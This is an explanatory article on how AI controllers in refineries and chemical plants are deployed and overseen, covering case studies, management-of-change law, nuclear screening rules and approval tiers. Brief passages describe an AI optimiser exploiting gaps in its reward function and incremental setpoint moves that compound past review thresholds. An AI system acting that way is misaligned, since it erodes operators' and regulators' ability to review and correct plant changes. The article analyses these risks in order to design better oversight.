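# Oversight of AI systems that autonomously modify industrial plants and infrastructure

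## How AI systems control and change industrial plants

Refineries, chemical works and gas-processing plants run largely under automatic control. Computers read thousands of instruments and move valves, while a small crew in a control room watches and steps in when conditions drift from normal. Since 2022, a few operating companies have handed part of that work to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI controller is an AI system whose outputs change a running process, either directly or through the plant's control system. One holds the liquid level in a distillation column in Japan, and a group of them adjusts a gas-treatment unit in Saudi Arabia. Other AI systems only warn or advise the crew, and more capable ones may eventually propose new equipment, different pipe routing or wider operating limits. Oversight of these systems means the checks that determine which changes go ahead, who can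 stop them, and who is responsible for the result.

### How a plant is controlled

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam or another heat source boils the liquid at the bottom. Vapour rises, and the substance with the lower boiling point collects at the top, where a condenser turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid runs back down the column to improve the separation, and the rest leaves as product. The other substance leaves at the bottom. When the two substances boil at nearly the same temperature, the separation needs a lot of heat, and small disturbances can spoil it, even rain cooling the equipment from outside.

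Instruments on the column measure temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level. Valves regulate the heat supply, the returning liquid and the two product streams. A control loop joins a measurement to a valve. Suppose engineers want the liquid at the bottom to stand at 50% of the gauge's range: that value is the setpoint. If the gauge reads 53%, the loop opens the outlet valve a little. Most loops calculate the correction by proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

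u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

Here e is the gap between the measured level and the setpoint, u is the valve position, and the three K values are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing.

The distributed control system consists of the computers that run these loops and display their state to the control-room operators. An operator can type in a new setpoint, or switch a loop to manual and position the valve by hand. Many plants run another layer above the loops, called advanced process control (APC). Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes APC as a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and feeds setpoints to the PID loops in real time. On the column, APC might raise the steam setpoint shortly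 before a colder feed arrives. Some plants add an optimiser above APC, which uses prices and energy costs to calculate operating targets for the whole unit. Usually, each layer passes targets to the one below it, and only the lowest layer moves valves.

The safety instrumented system is separate from the plant's ordinary controls and has its own sensors, logic and valves. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. If the pressure in the column passes the trip point, it cuts off the heat regardless of what the ordinary control loops are doing. Every AI deployment described below relies on this separation.

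According to Yokogawa, PID control copes badly with several outside disturbances at once and with targets that change often. APC struggles with rapid vaporisation, large changes in feed composition, and changes in machinery. Yokogawa aimed its AI controller at these situations, in which experienced operators suspend the conventional automation and work the valves themselves.

### What an AI system may change, and on whose authority

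An AI system could change four things about the column, and people can reverse some of these changes much more easily than others.

| What changes | Example on the column | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A setpoint | Hold the level at 48% instead of 50% | Type the old value back in and wait for the column to settle |
| Control logic | Let a trained model position a valve in place of a PID loop or an operator | Restore the earlier configuration and check that it still works |
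| An operating procedure | Start the column up in a different order | Reissue the old procedure and brief every shift |
| The physical plant | Add a heat exchanger to recover more waste heat | Shut down, drain the equipment and rebuild |

How easily a change can be reversed is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A setpoint is easier to change back than a new length of pipe, but it can do more harm within minutes if it is outside the operating envelope, the range of conditions within which engineers have shown the plant to be safe. Plants handle such cases through management of change, the formal procedure for authorising a modification before anyone makes it.

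The categories also overlap. When an operating company installs an AI controller that positions valves, it changes the control logic once, and the controller then makes thousands of small valve movements within that logic. If engineers later retrain the model, they change the logic again, though nothing on the site looks different.

AI systems also differ in how much authority they have, whatever kind of change they make. A system may advise an operator, who decides and acts. It may prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves, or it may act alone while people watch. Yokogawa divides its AI products similarly. One type suggests setpoints to operators, another enters setpoints into existing control loops, and the third sets valve positions directly. The American control-system maker Honeywell (2026) announced in October that customers can choose to run its Forge Cognition platform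 in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and that operators can override it at any time.

A widely used industry scale from the consultancy ARC Advisory Group combines the two questions. It grades plants from level 0, where people make every decision, to level 5, where the facility largely directs itself. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that a survey of 400 executives by the equipment maker Schneider Electric put the energy and chemicals sector at an average of 3.52 on this scale. This average is hard to interpret as a measure of AI, because level 2 is ordinary PID control and level 3 requires only that automation recognise defined abnormal conditions and correct them within programmed limits, which conventional software can do. The executives also rated their own companies.

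### How a reinforcement-learning controller is trained and connected

Yokogawa's controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

At each step the program receives the state of the process (levels, temperatures, flows, perhaps the weather) and chooses an action, such as positions for two valves. It then receives a reward, r. Engineers write the reward function. For a distillation column it might add points for a level close to target and for heat drawn from waste streams, and subtract points for product that fails its specification. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

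E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A controller trained this way can accept a small loss now for a steadier column in an hour. It will also pursue whatever the reward function leaves unguarded, which is why Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, called the design of that function the key to the method in the release by Yokogawa (2023).

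Factorial kernel dynamic policy programming combines three techniques. Dynamic policy programming penalises large changes from one policy to the next, which keeps learning steady when trials are few. The kernel part estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from its similarity to states already visited. The factorial part splits a joint decision about many valves into smaller ones. This greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider, since with ten possible positions each, two valves have a hundred combinations and six have a million. Chemical Processing reports about 30 learning trials.

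Because trial and error on a live column would be dangerous, Yokogawa's engineers trained the algorithm for the first full deployment on a simulator built from the plant's design information. They then ran the trained model on past operating data to check whether it stayed stable and what it did when problems had occurred. Next, they ran it on live data and also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the distributed control system only after these tests, with the existing interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless set conditions hold) in place and a plan for what the crew would do if the AI malfunctioned.

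The FKDPP controller was trained on a simulator, which is a model of the plant, so an error in the simulator could pass into the controller. The later checks against real data exist to catch such errors. Chemical Processing describes FKDPP as learning directly from operational data instead of relying on pre-built process models, and Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes control strategies derived "without predefined models". Both descriptions most likely mean that the algorithm, unlike classical APC, doesn't need equations of the process inside it.

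### The Yokkaichi column

The first and best-documented deployment was on a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022, when JSR's rubber business passed to the ENEOS group and became ENEOS Materials. Staff had tried and failed to automate two of the column's valves with the distributed control system and with APC. Operators therefore adjusted both by hand about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while drawing as much heat as possible from waste streams. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave these details at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, as reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa.

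The companies began work in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. After the simulator training, operators spent six months reviewing the AI's recommended valve positions and entering the ones they accepted. The team trained the model further when its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. The AI controller then ran the two valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Rule-based limits bounded its outputs, the alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no product outside specification during that period.

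The operators were more uneasy than the summary suggests. They were able to stop the AI themselves, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalled that they called several times during those 35 days to ask whether it was all right to do so, because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The test resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system. Sakura says it has now run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like to narrow that to about 2%.

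The best-known number from Yokkaichi is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 release, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level and the carbon dioxide associated with that steam. The 40% therefore applies to one duty on one column, not to the energy use of the whole plant. The release gives no tonnages, so the absolute steam savings are unclear. Chemical Processing also attributes the 40% to the 35-day run, but Yokogawa's 2022 announcement of that run mentioned energy savings without a percentage, and the figure first appeared after the year-long test.

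A second discrepancy, over whether the controller changed along with the plant, matters more for oversight. Yokogawa's 2023 release lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. In a later account, the company says a new version of the model, with higher stability, started up in April 2022 after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model would have worked but the team chose to improve it, or if the accounts describe different shutdowns. The 2023 release suggests that the controller tolerates changes to the equipment around it. In the later account, people changed the control logic at the same time as the plant, so a reviewer would want to know what they tested before restarting.

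### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa's second large case is acid gas removal, a bigger and more tightly coupled process. Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. An acid gas removal unit washes them out with a solution of amines, chemicals that bind acidic gases, and then uses steam to boil the gases off so the solution can be reused. Circulating too much amine wastes steam and pumping power, while circulating too little leaves the natural gas outside its specification.

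At Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated FKDPP agents now control this unit. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that the companies had introduced them in three phases, section by section, until the AI controlled the core of the process. The engineers again trained the agents on a simulator and connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. Engineer Live instead describes the phases as starting with the simulator work and ending with the connection to the control system. The two accounts therefore differ on whether three successive parts of the live unit came under AI control or whether the first phase took place only on a simulator.

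Yokogawa reported 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. It called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was under way. The announcement does not state how long the comparison lasted or whether the engineers corrected for gas throughput and composition, both of which affect how much amine and steam a unit needs. The percentages are believable for a unit that crews had been running with a comfortable margin, which is common.

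### Borouge and Port Arthur

Honeywell's recent work builds on plant alarms. Its software predicts problems and either warns the operator or, in the newest version, corrects them.

At the Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, the plastics producer Borouge and Honeywell completed an AI proof of concept in a live production environment. The January 2026 announcement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), projected gains of up to 20% in efficiency, a 20% cut in downtime and operating costs up to 15% lower. When Honeywell (2026) launched the underlying product, Experion Cognition, in June, it again described potential gains at Ruwais but published no measured ones. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) gives the clearest account of what the AI did. Russ Ford, who writes for Honeywell, reports that an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal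 situations on its own with minimal operator oversight, and he calls the trial a closed-loop operation. He does not specify which valves or setpoints the agent could move, how many situations it handled, or how often a person stepped in.

An AI had already been running the butadiene column at Yokkaichi for years when Borouge's chief operating officer presented the trial as the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. Butadiene is a petrochemical, so the claim holds only if it refers to the work of a control room rather than the control of a single column.

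The pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, gives the AI much less authority and has been described in far more detail. It covers a delayed coker, a unit that cracks heavy residual oil with heat and leaves solid coke behind in large drums. Dips in steam pressure there can trip a compressor, which shuts the unit down and sends gas to the flare. The AI only predicts the dips, so that operators can cut steam to less important equipment themselves in time.

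Accounts differ on how much time it gives them. Honeywell (2025) reported an average of 12 minutes' warning before an alarm, based on five forecast events. Frederic Robert, a TotalEnergies engineer, gave the same average for five pressure dips, against a target of 10 to 15 minutes, in Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) reported the average as "up to 12 minutes". Ford, writing in August 2026, put it at up to 10 minutes. Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, described predictions 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before in Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026).

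Part of the confusion probably comes from combining results from different pilots. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the Chevron and TotalEnergies pilots together, and Ford's lower figure may derive from that range. Klein's figure may describe a later version of the model, since he attributes a longer lead time to added input variables. The 12-minute average has the clearest basis, though five events is a very small sample. Neither Honeywell nor the two engineers reported how many false alarms or missed dips occurred. Warning time alone cannot show whether the tool helps, because a false alarm can lead an operator to shed steam users and disturb the unit unnecessarily.

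Klein's talk is the most candid of these accounts. Operators had acted on at least two of the alerts. A model that forecast when the coke drums would fill reached 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it because drum switching depends on conditions outside the model. Another model forecasts when coke needs to be cleared from the heater tubes. In November 2025, Robert had reported only one test event for it, and in June 2026 Klein put its accuracy at about 75%. Klein had been pessimistic about AI on the plant floor but changed his mind for this unit, adding that "it's not plug-and-play and needs support".

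### Who measured the results

All of the savings and warning times above come from vendors or their customers, and the customers mostly reported them in the vendor's publications or at its conferences. Trade magazines repeat the numbers without taking their own measurements. The steam savings at Yokkaichi and Fadhili should be fairly easy to check. An outside engineer would need metered steam and amine data from before and after the change, corrected for throughput, feed and weather, and preferably some weeks in between with the AI switched off. None of the announcements includes such data.

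The controller's four years in service are better evidence that it works on this column than the percentages are. ENEOS Materials could return to manual control on any day but has not, and it would be unlikely to keep using a controller that spoiled product. The record is weaker evidence that such systems would work elsewhere, because companies seldom announce the pilots they abandon and because the ENEOS team chose its column carefully. Sakura said the team looked for a process with frequent operator actions, a clear control objective and useful data, and deliberately left alone the loops that conventional control already handled well.

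The most useful source on how common such systems are comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, which has no product to sell. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors. About 150 came from an anonymous online survey that the HSE ran between August and November 2024, mainly through LinkedIn, and HSE staff supplied the rest from their own knowledge. The researchers removed 47 further entries that were duplicates, invalid, or wishes for the future.

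The team sorted the free-text answers with a language model, which turned each answer and each category description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each answer went into the category whose vector pointed in the most similar direction, or into "Other" if none was similar enough. On a sample of 100 answers, this method agreed with human judgement about 84% of the time for the broad categories.

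Health and safety management, mostly drafting documents with generative AI, accounted for 25.9% of the uses. Control of plant and equipment accounted for 21.0%, or about 52 cases. This category also includes driverless vehicles, warehouse robots and drones, and construction, logistics and manufacturing dominate it. A third of all uses fell under "Other". Chambers and colleagues state that the respondents selected themselves, that their knowledge of AI varied widely and that the sample is not statistically representative of British industry. The survey shows that AI controls equipment in many sectors, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of plants where this happens, and its data are now two years old.

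### Proposals to change the plant itself

The documented AI controllers work within limits that people have set, on equipment that people have chosen. The controller at Yokkaichi has two outputs, both valve positions, and further training could not add a third. Plans for the next few years mostly extend this pattern. In Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*, Henrik Hahn of the German chemical producer Evonik explained that Evonik and the engineering group Siemens intend to start new functions in observing and advisory modes, then move them to closed-loop action within defined safety boundaries. Today's optimisers adjust setpoints within one operating mode, but Axel Lorenz of Siemens expects later systems to move a plant between modes, which would extend AI control to work covered by operating procedures.

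An AI system that proposes a redesign must choose which vessels and heat exchangers to install, how to connect them, which chemicals to use and how far to extend operating limits. Computer-aided search for process designs is an old branch of chemical engineering, and researchers have applied reinforcement learning to it in simulation. The output is a flowsheet, a diagram of equipment and streams. Engineers must still cost the design, check it for hazards and build it.

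Commercial software for operating plants is also moving toward recommending changes to them. In October 2026 Honeywell announced Forge Plant Cognition, which is designed to find bottlenecks across connected units and recommend ways around them. It is due to launch first at the Dangote refinery in Lekki, Nigeria. Honeywell estimates a gross benefit of more than $60 million a year at full capacity, based on preliminary data, but states that it does not guarantee the figure. Some bottlenecks can be fixed by changing a setpoint, but if a pump or heat exchanger is too small, the sensible recommendation is new equipment.

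Respondents to the HSE's survey also reported using generative AI to draft risk assessments and to help with hazard and operability studies, in which specialists go through a design section by section and ask what happens if each flow, pressure or temperature departs from its intended value. One AI system could therefore propose a change to a plant while another drafts the safety assessment, and both might miss the same hazards.

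The evidence for a redesign is also likely to be weaker than the evidence for the controller at Yokkaichi. Engineers there could compare the controller with years of operating records from the same column, let operators try its advice for six months, and switch it off if they disliked the results. A unit that has not been built has no operating records, so the main evidence for it may come from the same simulator that was used to propose it. Switching off the AI also does not remove new pipework that has already been installed.

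## Which changes need approval, and at what level

A plant's management-of-change procedure determines who reviews a modification, what they check and who can authorise it. Few people in the industry appreciated the need for one in 1974, when a makeshift pipe failed at a chemical works in eastern England. Engineers and regulators designed later procedures for changes that people propose one at a time, so applying them takes some interpretation when an AI controller moves a setpoint every minute or engineers retrain it on new data.

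### The Flixborough explosion

The Nypro works at Flixborough made a raw material for nylon by oxidising cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of connected reactors. On 27 March 1974 staff found a crack in reactor 5 that was leaking cyclohexane. The next day, before they knew what had caused the crack, managers decided to remove the reactor and join reactors 4 and 6 with a temporary bypass pipe so that production could continue.

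The bypass ruptured on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June, while the crew was restarting the plant. Cyclohexane escaped, formed a cloud and exploded. Twenty-eight workers died, 18 of them in the control room, where nobody survived. More people would have died on a weekday, according to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, because the main office block was empty that afternoon. *Disaster of Chemical Plant at Flixborough* reports that the blast damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories outside the works.

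The engineers had made only limited calculations for the bypass, and none for its dog-legged shape or for the bellows, the flexible joints that connected it to the reactors. HSE also found that they produced no drawing and never pressure-tested the installed pipe. An interviewee told Chemistry World that someone had apparently sketched the layout in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe went into service on a few scaffold poles, although, according to the chemical engineer Richard Mundy in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, staff had at one stage proposed supports that might have prevented the failure.

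Engineers still disagree about why the bypass broke when it did, after two months in use. HSE mentions a possible fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe, a theory that the Court of Inquiry dismissed as highly improbable. Another article in The Chemical Engineer's anniversary series *Flixborough 50 Years On* favours the theory that water mixed suddenly with hot cyclohexane. A study for HSE in 2000 confirmed that this could raise the pressure by almost 4 bar. Whichever theory is right, nobody at the works had established how much pressure the bypass could withstand.

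The crack in reactor 5 came from an even less conspicuous change. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the outside of the reactor to deal with an earlier small leak. An additive had made that water rich in nitrates, which attack steel under stress, and the shell cracked. Mundy thinks a formal review might have missed this, because catching it required both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how the steel corrodes. An AI controller could cause similar slow damage by running a cooler or a pump in an unfamiliar way while every control-room reading stayed normal.

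Temporary changes have a poor record more generally. AIChE's *Manage Temporary Changes* (2012) describes a crew that connected a pressure transmitter with light tubing because the job was urgent and supposedly temporary. Nobody reviewed the change. About three years later the tubing ruptured, material at 360 °C leaked and caught fire, and the plant burned down.

### What counts as a change under American law

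The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required management of change since the 1990s under 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The rule covers processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. The current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal rules.

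Under paragraph (l), the employer needs written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, those procedures must cover:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

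The employer must also update the safety information and operating procedures, and train the affected workers before the process restarts. The technical basis will probably be the difficult part of an AI proposal, because reviewers need a physical explanation that an engineer can check, in addition to a forecast of higher output.

The regulation exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump with the same flow, pressure rating and materials as the old one would qualify. A new version of an AI controller would probably not qualify, even with the same inputs and outputs, because the specification of a trained model would have to cover how it behaves in every condition the plant may meet, and few specifications could do that. Appendix C to the regulation, which is non-binding guidance, also lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes.

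The appendix lets operators adjust the process within the established limits on pressure, temperature and flow without a management-of-change review, since they need that freedom, but it requires review and written approval for running outside those limits. This is the most important distinction for AI controllers. The appendix also lists changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality as process changes, and improving yield is the usual reason for buying an AI optimiser. The two passages are compatible if an optimiser may look for better yield within the existing limits but may not change them.

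OSHA lets employers decide who approves each change. Its guidance suggests that a checklist and one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Mundy recommends matching the approver's seniority to the risk that remains after safeguards. Changes to the safety instrumented system fall under a separate standard, ISA-84, which requires a procedure for reviewing and approving every modification except like-for-like replacement, according to the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*.

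### Two nuclear screening rules

Nuclear regulators have had to be more precise, because a reactor operator makes many changes a year and the regulator cannot examine them all. In the United States, a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the operator, as holder of the licence, can decide alone. The operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents that its designers considered. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* contains eight criteria. The operator must obtain a licence amendment first if the change would:

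1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident in the report
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident in the report
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
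7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from the method of analysis that the report used to show that the plant is safe

An operator also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications in its licence. For changes it approves itself, it must keep a written evaluation of why no amendment was necessary and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months.

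The fifth and sixth criteria make no exception for a "minimal" effect. A change that could cause a new kind of accident goes to the regulator even if the accident seems unlikely, which is sensible because people are bad at estimating how likely unfamiliar accidents are. This would also be a good rule for changes proposed by AI, since a search through thousands of plant designs may well end in a combination of equipment that no one has operated.

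The eighth criterion covers the methods of calculation. An operator could make a risky change look harmless by switching to a more favourable computer model. According to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's staff concluded in 1997 that a valid comparison needs the same method for the plant before and after the change. Likewise, if an AI system proposes a redesign based on a new simulator, engineers should run the existing plant through that simulator too. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the improvement comes from the redesign or the simulator.

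The proposed rule would also let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase under the first two criteria is minimal. The main estimates are the expected frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. An operator would still have to preserve its safety margins and layers of protection, and could use only a risk model that the NRC had accepted in an earlier application. Most chemical plants have no risk model of that quality, so they could not easily adopt this method. The other criteria are easier to adapt by substituting toxic or flammable material for radioactive material.

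*Licence Condition 22*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), covers modifications to existing nuclear plant. The condition requires every licensee to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety, and to classify each one by its safety significance. The licensee may have to divide the work into stages. ONR can make a stage a hold point, where the licensee cannot continue without ONR's formal consent, and can also direct a licensee to stop.

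The grade depends on what could happen if people got the modification wrong. In guidance on a related condition for plants under construction, ONR tells inspectors to check that the classification allows for a modification being "inadequately conceived or executed". So a proposer can't lower the grade by promising that the design is good. Under such a test, the Flixborough bypass's grade would have reflected the potential for a large release of hot cyclohexane, however simple the pipe looked.

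British nuclear licences also define "modification" broadly. The definition in *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* includes replacements, refurbishment, repairs and alterations to the safety case, so even a like-for-like replacement receives a grade, though usually a low one. A broad definition is better for AI controllers because someone then reviews every new software version at least briefly, without first having to settle whether it is really the same as the old one.

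### Setpoint moves, installation and retraining

A controller that acts once a minute makes 1,440 moves a day, too many for any panel to review individually. OSHA's guidance doesn't require such review. A move within the established limits counts as operation, just as it would if an operator had entered the value. Installing the controller alters the control logic, so it counts as a change, and engineers should review it as one.

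Established limits may not be safe for an optimiser. Operators usually keep some distance from a temperature limit and approach it only occasionally. An optimiser whose reward is higher near the limit will hold the process there for months, and equipment that tolerates an hour at 155 °C may corrode faster after a year at that temperature. Limits on separate variables can also be too loose in combination. A reactor might be safe at its highest permitted temperature if coolant flow is high, and at its lowest permitted coolant flow if the temperature is low, but unsafe at both limits at once. The review before installation should therefore check whether the existing limits are still safe when a controller stays near them for long periods or reaches several at once.

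Retraining alters the control logic again, so it needs its own review, even though human operators learn every day without one. An operator's habits change gradually and colleagues can notice, whereas a retrained model can respond differently to a rare upset as soon as it enters service. Engineers can also freeze a model and test it before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a person.

Some systems make it harder to tell when retraining has happened. Imubit's *Process Safety Management and the Role of Industrial AI*, a vendor's marketing article, describes AI models that continuously update their representation of the process, and a product that writes setpoints to the distributed control system in real time. Imubit doesn't explain whether the model that writes the setpoints also retrains while in service, or whether a person approves each update. An operating company should settle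 this before signing the contract. If the control policy updates itself continuously, no one can test a finished version, and each day's controller is strictly speaking a new modification. Freezing the policy between reviewed updates avoids this problem but reduces performance somewhat.

A change to the plant can also make an unchanged model unsafe. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States and abroad, warns that alterations to production processes can affect a model's performance. A new heat exchanger or a different grade of feed takes the controller outside the conditions it learned from. The form for an ordinary equipment change therefore needs a question about which AI controllers use data from the equipment or control it.

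### Approving a set of changes in advance

Reviewing every retraining from scratch would be slow, a problem the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also faced with medical devices. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and wants to retrain it each year. A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since Congress amended the law in December 2022, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

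The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make. The second is a protocol that sets out how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the results the new version must achieve. In the third, the company assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes under that protocol without another submission. Anything outside the plan, such as using the software to look for tumours, goes through the normal process.

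The idea also works well for routine retraining of an AI controller. A plan for a column like the one at Yokkaichi could allow engineers to retrain the model twice a year on recent operating data, without changing the inputs, outputs, reward function or hard limits. Engineers would run each new version through the same set of simulated upsets and reject it if the liquid level strayed more than 5% from target or if it did worse than the previous version in any upset. They would keep the old version ready to load. OSHA requires employers to address the technical basis and safety effects before each change. Employers could do much of that work once, in the plan, and add a short record for each retraining.

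A predetermined change plan works less well for larger changes. A maker of stroke software can test a new version on thousands of stored scans, because the software's answer does not alter the scan. A controller changes the process that produces its next readings, so old records can't fully show what would have happened under a new policy. Engineers need a simulator for that, and simulators are least reliable in the unusual conditions that matter most for safety. Stroke software also runs in much the same way at many hospitals, so they can learn from each other's problems, but most chemical plants are one of a kind. To cover a higher reactor temperature or a new pipe route, the plan would have to contain the complete hazard review in advance, so it would not replace that review.

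The FDA is independent of the company whose plan it approves. But under OSHA's rule, an employer authorises its own changes, so a plant's plan might have no outside reviewer.

The NRC's proposed rule contains the nearest parallel in heavy industry. A reactor operator now generally needs approval to replace an analysis method in its safety report. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve the operator's programme for checking computer models, and the operator could then change methods without asking each time. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains that a single generic programme would not be appropriate because reactors and methods differ too much, so each method would need its own approved process. This supports limiting each plan to one controller on one unit, rather than authorising a company to modify its AI systems in general.

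The plan for reactors also has no track record yet. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026, and the NRC took comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

### How small steps escape a threshold

Any threshold for review creates a gap below it. Suppose a plant requires a review for any increase in feed rate above 1%, and an AI controller raises the feed by 0.5% twenty times. None of the steps reaches the trigger, but they compound:

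1.005²⁰ ≈ 1.105

The feed rate is now about 10.5% above where it started, and nobody has reviewed any of the changes. An optimiser that makes a small change, measures a better result and makes another will produce this pattern in ordinary use, as would a cautious engineer, without any attempt to evade the rule.

Because the plant compares each step only with the one before, repeated 0.5% changes never reach the 1% limit that triggers a review. Measured from a fixed baseline, the second step would bring the total to 1.0025% and trigger the review. A 1% limit on the total may be too strict for a feed rate that varies with demand, so a plant could combine two limits, for example 1% for any single step and 3% in total since the last full review. The total limit would then stop the sixth 0.5% step, because five steps add up to about 2.5% and six to just over 3%.

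Under 10 CFR 50.59, American reactor operators compare each proposed change with a safety report that already includes the effects of earlier changes made under the same rule. Several minimal increases in accident frequency could therefore accumulate without a licence amendment. The design limits in the seventh criterion prevent some of this accumulation, and the summaries every two years give the NRC a chance to notice the rest. A chemical plant that copied only the phrase "minimal increase" would have neither protection.

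A fixed baseline temperature would trigger a pointless review every year, because catalysts lose activity with age and operators compensate by raising the temperature over months. Reviewers should instead approve a planned temperature curve for the life of the catalyst and measure deviations from that. A controller could also move ten variables by 2.9% each without breaking any individual limit, so it helps to add limits on results that combine many variables, such as the total heat the reactor gives off or the spare capacity of its cooling system. Only a full review should reset the baseline, and the AI system should not have permission to edit it.

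Retrained models can drift in the same way. If engineers compare each new model only with its predecessor, slight losses of performance in rare upsets can pass every time and add up to a large loss over ten versions. They should also compare each new model with the first version that a panel approved.

Temporary changes also accumulate, usually because people forget them. OSHA's guidance recommends a time limit for each, and Mundy suggests that managers track how many are in place and how many are past their due date. An AI controller that learns while a temporary pipe or sensor bypass is in place may come to depend on it, so reversing the change would also require checking the controller.

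### An invented proposal at a solvent plant

In this invented example, a plant makes a flammable solvent in a reactor that normally runs at 150 °C. Engineers have shown that it is safe up to 155 °C, and the safety instrumented system shuts it down at 165 °C. The AI controller can set the temperature between 149 °C and 151 °C on its own, and operators can approve up to 153 °C. A burner destroys the off-gas, which is the gas that leaves the reactor with some unused raw material in it. The AI system now proposes raising the reactor temperature to 158 °C and rerouting part of the off-gas back to the reactor feed. It predicts 6% more output.

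The proposal and three smaller changes belong at different levels of approval:

| Change | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature from 150 °C to 150.5 °C | Automatic | It stays in the range that reviewers gave the controller, and the controller can reverse it within minutes. |
| Hold 153 °C for one shift to process a poor batch of feed | Control room | It is inside the safe range but outside the controller's own. An operator can check for maintenance or faulty equipment and return to 150 °C at the end of the shift. |
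| Retrain the controller with a new off-gas analyser as an input | Panel | It changes the control logic, and a faulty analyser could mislead the controller. A plan for routine retraining would not cover a new input. |
| Run at 158 °C and return off-gas to the feed | Board and regulator, after the panel | It goes beyond the safe range, needs new pipework, and could create a new type of accident and alter emissions. |

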